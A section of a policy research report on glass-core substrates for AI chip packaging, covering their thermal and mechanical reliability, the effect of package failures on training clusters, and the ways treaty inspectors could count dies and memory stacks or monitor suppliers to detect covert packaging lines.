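The copper in the vias helps carry heat through the glass core, since copper conducts heat about 400 times as well as glass. Vias 80 microns wide and 250 microns apart would fill 8% of the core and let it carry heat downward about 33 times as well as solid glass. They would do little to spread heat sideways, so hot spots could persist. *Thermal and Electrical Study of Glass Interposers* (Okonkwo, Alomari et al., 2025) reports a surface temperature rise of at most 2.9 °C in tests of glass interposers with vias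 100 to 400 microns apart. Those interposers were for packages that combine electronics and optics, which are probably much easier to cool than a 700-watt processor.

Large currents can also slowly move copper atoms and open gaps in a wire, a process called electromigration. Park and colleagues warn that current concentrates at narrow waists, seams and breaks in the seed layer. But an ordinary via carries far less current for its size than copper can handle. If 5,000 vias 80 microns wide shared 1,000 amperes, each would carry about 4,000 amperes per square centimetre, while copper wires inside chips commonly carry around a million. Even if a void left only a twentieth of the copper in place, the current density would be about 80,000. Electromigration is therefore more likely to break a via that was already badly filled than to wear out a good one.

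### What thermal-cycling tests have found

Engineers test how long parts will last by moving them repeatedly between hot and cold chambers. The table lists tests on glass vias and cores. The Dai Nippon Printing tests and the 2026 work on AI servers are recent, while the two older results come from the review by Zhang and colleagues.

| Test | Temperature range (°C) | Cycles | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
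| Copper-filled vias, Dai Nippon Printing, 2025 | −55 to 150 | 500 | 17 chips | No significant change in resistance |
| Copper-lined vias, Dai Nippon Printing, 2025 | −40 to 85 | 1,000 | Not given | No significant change in resistance |
| Cores for AI servers, 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Design changes eliminated one type of crack |
| Vias, Wang and colleagues, 2024 | −55 to 150 | 1,000 | Not given | Glass cracked after 300 cycles |
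| Interposer with vias 100 microns apart, older | −40 to 125 | 1,000 | Not given | No obvious cracks or peeling |
| Very thin interposer, older | Not given | 3,000 | 20 chains of vias | Wiring peeled on 3 |

The Dai Nippon Printing results, from Kuramochi's *Large Scale Glass Substrate for High Performance Computing Application*, seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who saw cracks after 300 cycles over the same temperature range. But Wang's group looked for cracks while Kuramochi measured resistance, and a crack in the glass doesn't necessarily break the copper beside it. Kuramochi's parts also had a layer of polymer on both sides of the glass to absorb strain. Glass can probably crack well before the circuit stops working, but the crack may later spread and break the wiring.

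The samples are small. If none of 17 chips fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Three failures in 20 are consistent with any rate from about 3% to 38%. These test parts also have far fewer holes than the 50,000 or so in a processor's core, and no large dies pull on them.

The closest work to a real AI package is *Comprehensive Failure Analysis and Mitigation of Glass Core Substrate Defects* (2026), presented in October. It covers small cracks from hole-making, cracks between vias after metal filling, and splits after the build-up layers went on. A soft layer of the right thickness and stiffness suppressed the cracks between vias, and better build-up materials eliminated the splits after temperature cycling. This suggests that a capable maker can fix the known problems one at a time. It is much weaker evidence that a new production line could do the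 same, because its operators would have to find the right materials themselves.

The industry has also not agreed on a common way of testing. In October 2025, 15 companies joined a group led by the German research institute Fraunhofer IZM that will test glass panels under thermal cycling, moisture and vibration, according to LPKF (2025). In SEMI's *Glass Core Substrate Market and Development Trends* (2026), the companies closest to final assembly, which would have to deal with customers' complaints, are the most cautious about when glass cores will reach the market.

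### How many cycles a training project would need

Engineers usually convert test cycles into years of use with the Coffin-Manson relation, which describes how metal wears out when something bends it back and forth. *Thermal Cycling Reliability of Hybrid Pixel Sensor Modules* (2025) describes this process in the solder of a particle detector. Mismatched expansion shears each joint one way and then the other until it fails. The number of cycles a joint survives falls as a power n of the strain per cycle. Strain is roughly proportional to the temperature swing, so

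cycles in use = cycles in test × (swing in test / swing in use)ⁿ

For solder, the damage per cycle often grows with about the square of the temperature swing. A common test runs from −40 to 125 °C, a swing of 165 degrees. If a processor warms from 25 °C when off to 80 °C under load, its swing is 55 degrees, a third as large. One test cycle then does about as much damage as nine cycles in use.

| Use | Full swings | Equivalent test cycles |
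|---|---|---|
| Commercial server, five years, four swings a day | 7,300 | 811 |
| Commercial server, five years, one swing a day | 1,825 | 203 |
| Training project, two years, one swing a day | 730 | 81 |
| Training project, two years, one swing a week | 104 | 12 |

A training run keeps its processors hot for weeks, so the bottom row may be more realistic than the one above it. A package that failed a customer's test at 200 or 300 cycles could not be sold, but it might still last through the run. The failure of Samsung's prototype at a customer is therefore weak evidence about whether a state could use similar packages.

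Smaller temperature swings add to the total. If pauses to save or reload data changed the temperature by 20 degrees once an hour, two years of use would add about 260 test cycles. This estimate is probably too high, because the relation counts only permanent strain and a small swing may cause very little of it.

The solder under the package is the part most likely to wear out in this way. If a glass core doubles the strain in those joints, as in Unimicron's simulation, their life falls to a quarter under this relation. Joints that would last five years with a resin core would then last 15 months, close to the length of a training project. Most commercial packages have more margin than that, and a state could reduce the strain by choosing glass that expands more.

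### Why the conversion may mislead for glass

The Coffin-Manson relation was developed for metals, which build up damage gradually. Glass may instead survive thousands of mild cycles and then break on the first one that puts too much stress on an existing flaw.

Silicon is brittle like glass, so tests of silicon detector modules at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, are a useful warning. *Extended thermal cycling of ATLAS ITk strip modules* (2025) reports that one module in ten had broken in earlier cycling between 40 and −35 °C. When the lower limit was −44 °C, four out of five broke, and the fifth was still intact after 181 cycles. The temperature swing had grown only from 75 to 84 degrees, which would raise the damage per cycle by 25% if n were 2. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the colder limit pushed most modules past a breaking stress.

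Engineers sometimes use a much larger n, of 6 or more, for brittle materials, so the result depends more on the exponent than on the experiment. The cracks that Wang and colleagues saw after 300 cycles correspond to about 4,200 swings of 55 degrees if n is 2, and about 800,000 if n is 6. Both numbers would be more than enough for a two-year project, but they are not reliable forecasts for glass.

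How long such packages would last depends more on the worst single temperature change than on the average one. Soldering is often the worst, because it heats the package above 200 °C, and a core that is going to crack from heat alone may well crack then. Such cracks would reduce assembly yield, before the processor joins a cluster. Cracks can also grow slowly under a steady load in damp air, but a project lasting one or two years gives them less time to grow than a commercial server's life does.

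### Failures in a large cluster

A large training run usually needs all its processors to work in step. When one fails, the run stops until a spare takes over, then resumes from the last saved copy of the model. If failures come every M hours on average, saving takes s hours, and a restart takes r hours, the best saving schedule loses about √(2s/M) + r/M of the time.

The table assumes that saving takes three minutes, a restart takes half an hour, engineers replace each failed package, and failures come at a steady rate. It counts only failures caused by the packages.

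| Packages failing in a year | Processors in the cluster | Hours between failures | Training time lost | Replacements in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 171 | 3% | 100 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 39 | 6% | 450 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 13 | 13% | 1,400 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 28 | 8% | 620 |
| 20% | 6,000 | 6.5 | 20% | 2,700 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 2 | About 45% | 8,300 |

A small cluster could tolerate packages too unreliable for any company to buy. Losing 13% of the training time would delay a six-month run by less than a month. Failures would not slow the cluster's construction much either. A production line that delivered 100 packages a month would have about 430 in service after five months if half failed each year, compared with 500 if none did. Poor durability therefore offers little protection against a project near the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 operations.

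Poor cooling would shorten the packages' life further. If hot spots raised the full-load temperature by 10 degrees, the temperature swing would grow from 55 to 65 degrees, and solder joints would last about 28% fewer cycles. Heat would also slow the memory beside the processor.

Supplying replacements becomes the main difficulty at larger scale. Workers can swap a failed module in minutes, but the state would usually lose the dies and memory inside it. A cluster of 6,000 processors that lost half its packages each year would need about 8,300 more processor dies and 41,500 more memory stacks over two years, which is more than it took to build the cluster.

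## How could inspectors detect or close this route?

Every AI package needs at least one processor die, and nearly all need several stacks of HBM, whatever the core is made of. A treaty body could therefore count dies and HBM stacks as they leave the factories, without monitoring glass substrates. This is the strongest argument for leaving the machines that make glass substrates off a registry.

### Counting dies and memory

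If the count were complete, inspectors would know that each die was in a tracked package, in a known stockroom or destroyed, and an unreported packaging line would have no dies to package. The count would work equally well against resin cores, polymer interposers and processes not yet invented. It also involves few factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow.

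Krawec describes how the IAEA does something similar. A nuclear plant lists its material by type, quantity, location and form, and the agency compares the list with what its inspectors find. For a plant that makes dies, the same sum over a year would be

dies unaccounted for = opening stock + dies printed − dies shipped − dies destroyed − closing stock

Dies are easier to count than uranium powder because each wafer holds a fixed number of them and the testing machine records which ones work. Inspectors could also check the declared number of wafers against the plant's floor area and number of lithography machines, which limit how much it can make (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

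Counting memory stacks gives inspectors a separate check. Each processor model uses a fixed number of HBM stacks, such as five for an H100. If a packaging plant receives far more stacks than its package output accounts for, someone has to explain where the rest are. A few AI processors use ordinary memory instead of HBM, so for those inspectors have only the die count.

### Where the count could fail

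Packaging checks would do nothing about chips that are already packaged. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the chips whose owners Epoch AI could not identify, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Checks could still catch loose dies and HBM stacks in storage, because someone has to package them. The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues covers clusters of AI chips, so it would probably not include a stock of bare dies. The simplest remedy would be for parties to declare their stocks of dies and HBM when they join.

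Scrapped dies are a weak point in monitoring at the fab. If half the dies on a wafer fail, the plant produces as much scrap as product. Whether a die has failed is also partly a commercial judgement, since chip makers often switch off a faulty section and sell the rest. The draft treaty treats broken chips as working until its technical body certifies their destruction, and it bans the resale of salvaged parts without permission. Drafters could extend both rules to bare dies and memory stacks.

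Dies can also go to the wrong customer. In October 2024, TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC presumably counted those dies correctly, but the count did not show where they would end up.

Undeclared fabrication is the least likely monitoring failure for now. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, even if dangerous models come to need much less computing power, a hidden data centre will escape notice before a hidden fab does. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s draws about one megawatt and has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

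If inspectors failed to count 1,000 dies, satellites probably would not find the computers built from them. Packaging is the one manufacturing stage between the die count and the finished computers, which is the main reason to monitor it too. Wasil and colleagues compare layered monitoring to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* for largely independent layers, each of which could give evidence of compliance by itself.

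### When 2% of the dies go missing

Suppose a country's declared fabs make 1 million working H100-class dies a year, and its packaging plants receive 5 million memory stacks to go with them. At the end of the year, auditors can account for 98% of the dies. The other 20,000 may be missing because of a bookkeeping error, or they may be in use somewhere.

By the estimates used earlier for H100-class chips, 20,000 processors could pass 10^24 operations in about a day and reach 10^26 in two to five months. Even 390 to 1,000 processors, or 0.04 to 0.1% of the year's dies, could cross the 10^24 threshold in a month. To rule that out, auditors would have to account for the year's dies to within one in 1,000, or better.

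The auditors would check the memory next. Twenty thousand packages need 100,000 stacks, which is also 2% of the total. If the memory count balanced to within 0.2%, at most 10,000 stacks could be missing, enough for 2,000 packages. The scarcer part limits how many packages could be built, so a second count can lower the maximum even if both counts are imprecise. If the memory count was also 2% short, the auditors would need other evidence.

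A glass-core line packaging all 20,000 dies would have to start about 625 panels if half its cores were good, or about 3,100 if a tenth were. With 20 wiring layers on each panel, it would use between 3,300 and 16,000 square metres of build-up film, compared with 63 square metres for a dozen panels. An order for thousands of square metres from an unknown customer should stand out in the film supplier's records. The line would also need machines to place the dies accurately and a source of interposers or bridges.

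The value of packaging checks depends on how often they would find a real line and how often they would raise a false alarm, and nobody has measured either rate. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten such gaps are honest errors, and that a year of checks finds a real line half the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no line. An alarm would then raise the chance that the dies had been diverted from 10% to 53%. A year without an alarm would lower it only to about 5.5%, so the checks would be more useful for deciding where to look than for ruling out diversion.

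The two layers might also fail together. If the die count misses a diversion 30% of the time and the packaging checks miss it 50% of the time, both miss it 15% of the time, provided their failures are unrelated. But a government that falsified its fab's records could also pressure its own toolmakers and film buyers. If the packaging checks failed whenever the count did, the chance of missing the diversion would stay at 30%. Film and machines from foreign suppliers are therefore the most valuable part of the packaging layer.

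Monitoring glass provides little of this benefit, because a state has easier ways to avoid using a silicon interposer. If one undeclared line in ten used glass, which seems high, checks on glass tools alone could find at most a tenth of the undeclared lines. Checks on film and die-placement machines would cover nearly all of them.

### Machine lists and supplier reports

Adding glass-specific machines to a registry would take little effort while there are still only dozens of them. Inspectors would learn who can drill half-metre panels, but not what those owners make. Defining the machines by function would cover more of them but create more paperwork for display and optics companies. Neither kind of list would reveal an undeclared machine unless its seller reported it.

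Supplier reports on low-expansion glass would be the least useful, because most of that glass goes into displays. Reports on drilled panels would be more useful, and reports on build-up film would also cover resin lines.

Suppliers could start reporting before a treaty is in place. Under the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme, governments share trade data, including data on transactions below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Krawec rates the feasibility of a similar scheme for AI developers as medium, because it needs no new institution but depends on companies' goodwill. The same is probably true of a scheme for suppliers such as LPKF or Ajinomoto.

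Sellers could also vet their customers more closely. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends that chip exporters check who owns a buyer and compare its declared use with public records of its business. A laser maker could do the same at little cost. But these checks cannot show what happens to the machine after the sale.

### The false-alarm problem

Most of the companies that buy these machines make displays, optical links, sensors or radio filters, not AI processors. The number of legitimate users is also growing. *Glass substrates, TGV set to reshape 2027 advanced packaging race* (Han, 2026) describes companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China competing over glass, drilling, metal filling and lamination.

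Suppose 100 sites in the world own a panel-sized glass laser, and exactly one of them is an undeclared AI packaging line. A check of their business records flags the real line 80% of the time and each innocent site 10% of the time. On average it flags about ten innocent sites, so a flagged site has only about a 7% chance of being the real line. If inspectors then check which flagged sites buy build-up film, and that test flags 80% of real lines but only 5% of innocent sites, a site flagged by both tests has a 56% chance of being the real line.

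Film works well as the second test because a factory making screens, sensors or filters has little use for it. A company that openly makes ordinary substrates would fail both tests. So would BOE, but it has announced its line, and inspectors can visit it. A false alarm does much more harm when the company has declared nothing and has trade secrets to protect.

By the same arithmetic, inspectors cannot start with common equipment. If 1% of the 7,280 industrial femtosecond lasers sold in 2025 looked odd, inspectors would have about 73 leads a year from laser sales alone.

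On site, inspectors could learn more from the product than from the machines. JEDEC standardises the contacts under a memory stack, so an interposer or bridged substrate made for HBM has a recognisable pattern of very closely spaced pads. Sensors, displays and ordinary server processors lack this pattern. Inspectors would learn much less from a glass core without its wiring layers.

### Visiting factories

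Regular visits would mainly show whether declared plants make what they report. Inspectors could compare a plant's purchases of panels and film with the substrates it shipped. They could also look for a second, undeclared production line, since Iraq ran some of its uranium separators at a site the IAEA was already visiting.

The number of inspectors needed depends on how many kinds of factory the treaty covers. If four inspectors visited each of 60 substrate and advanced-packaging plants twice a year for three days, the visits would take 1,440 inspector-days a year, or about ten people who each spend 150 days a year in the field. Covering 2,000 display, circuit-board and glass factories in the same way would take about 320 people. Both plant counts are guesses, but the difference in scale is probably right.

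Visiting a random tenth of the 2,000 each year would need only 16 inspectors. A line that operated in one of them for two years would have a 19% chance of being visited. That may be enough to worry a company's managers, but it would hardly worry a government that had decided to break the treaty.

Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and would save them for high-risk cases. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake. She suggests starting with a cheap check and sending people when something looks wrong, an approach that would also suit packaging.

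Challenge inspections, which a party can request at a site it suspects, fit that role. Under Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, enough for the ten or so leads in the example above but not for 73.

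The draft treaty seriously weakens challenge inspections by requiring the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Even so, no member of the convention requested one in its first 25 years. Governments may be reluctant to accuse each other on evidence as uncertain as a suspicious order for film.

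### Intelligence and whistleblowers

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes cooperative checks, in which a state helps to demonstrate its own compliance, from unilateral ones such as satellite imagery and espionage. Finding an undeclared line would depend mainly on unilateral checks, but satellites would be of little use because a building that houses a small glass line looks like any other light-industrial building.

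People are a better source of evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers, and note that these need the least preparation. How well they work depends heavily on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If each insider had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a laboratory with five staff would have a 5% chance of exposure that year, and a factory with 300 staff would have a 95% chance. The smallest production lines are therefore the hardest to find this way too, although people at the fab, the memory supplier and the data centre might also talk.

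The draft would protect suppliers as well as employees, cancel contract terms that forbid reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues are cautious about cash rewards, which could look like paying people to betray their country. Rewards have worked in finance. Wasil and colleagues report that three whistleblowers in a case against Merrill Lynch received $83 million.

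Intelligence agencies could also look for covert packaging work by tracking the people who know how to do it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes agencies first identifying the people and organisations most likely to join a covert AI project, then using interviews, signals intelligence and financial records on hiring. For packaging, these people would probably be engineers experienced in plating and polishing glass panels. BOE, Samsung and Intel also want these engineers, so a job change alone would be weak evidence of a covert project. Agencies are also reluctant to show their evidence, which makes it hard for other countries to check.

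The table compares the options for a country with its own fabs. The ratings are judgements.

| Response | What it would reveal | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting dies and HBM | Missing parts, whatever the packaging method | Many small gaps from scrap and record errors | High, but at few sites |
| Listing glass machines by name | Who owns known models | Moderate, rising as sales grow | Low |
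| Listing tools by function | Also new and home-built machines, if declared | Higher | Low to moderate |
| Reports on glass sheet | Very little | Very many | Low |
| Reports on build-up film | New substrate makers, glass or resin | Few | Low |
| Visits to declared substrate and packaging plants | False declarations, second lines | Few | Moderate |
| Visits to all display, board and glass plants | Hidden lines, occasionally | Many | Very high |
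| Challenge inspections | What a suspected site makes | Depends on the tip | High per visit, including diplomatic cost |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Intent and location | Hard to judge | Moderate, and partly spent already |

### When to list glass tools

Makers' target dates, which have often slipped, suggest that if a treaty were signed soon, glass cores would not become common for a few years. Wang (2026), in *LG Innotek tackles glass substrate microcrack issue as 2028 production race heats*, reports that forecasts and suppliers' plans put first production at about 2028. Chang (2026), in *TSMC glass substrate rollout unlikely before 2030*, thinks headlines overstate the technology's progress in factories.

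Monitoring should start before volume production, because a pilot line can already make enough substrates to matter and equipment sales are easiest to trace now. But drafters who fix a detailed definition in 2026 could pick the wrong process, and would burden display and optics companies for years before inspectors had much to find. A reasonable compromise would be to require suppliers to keep and report sales records for panel-sized glass machines from the day the treaty takes effect. Routine visits to the machines' owners could wait until a processor with a glass core goes on sale.

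The draft's review procedure is too slow to manage this alone. Review conferences would take place every three years after the treaty took effect. If the treaty began in 2028, a tool left off the original list might not be added until 2031, after several years of sales. The technical body could propose a change sooner, but either Council member could veto it. The Director-General can make urgent changes that last 30 days, but only to the training limits, the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. Adding a phrase to the draft would extend this power to the equipment list.

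Article VIII of the draft might also reveal new processes before anyone had to list a tool. It restricts research that advances the making of AI-relevant chips or their components, and Scher and colleagues want it to cover new chipmaking methods that escape tracking. If the treaty's research division decided that glass cores for AI processors fell under this rule, it could place the work under monitoring or ban it. Monitoring would show inspectors the pilot lines years before production. A ban would be hard to justify because the same research serves ordinary server chips and optical links.

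A yearly technical review of packaging would probably work better than either procedure. Parties would declare any new way of joining processors to memory once it reached a pilot line, and the technical body would decide which machines to add. It should also be able to remove machines that have become so common that reporting every sale would mostly produce false alarms.
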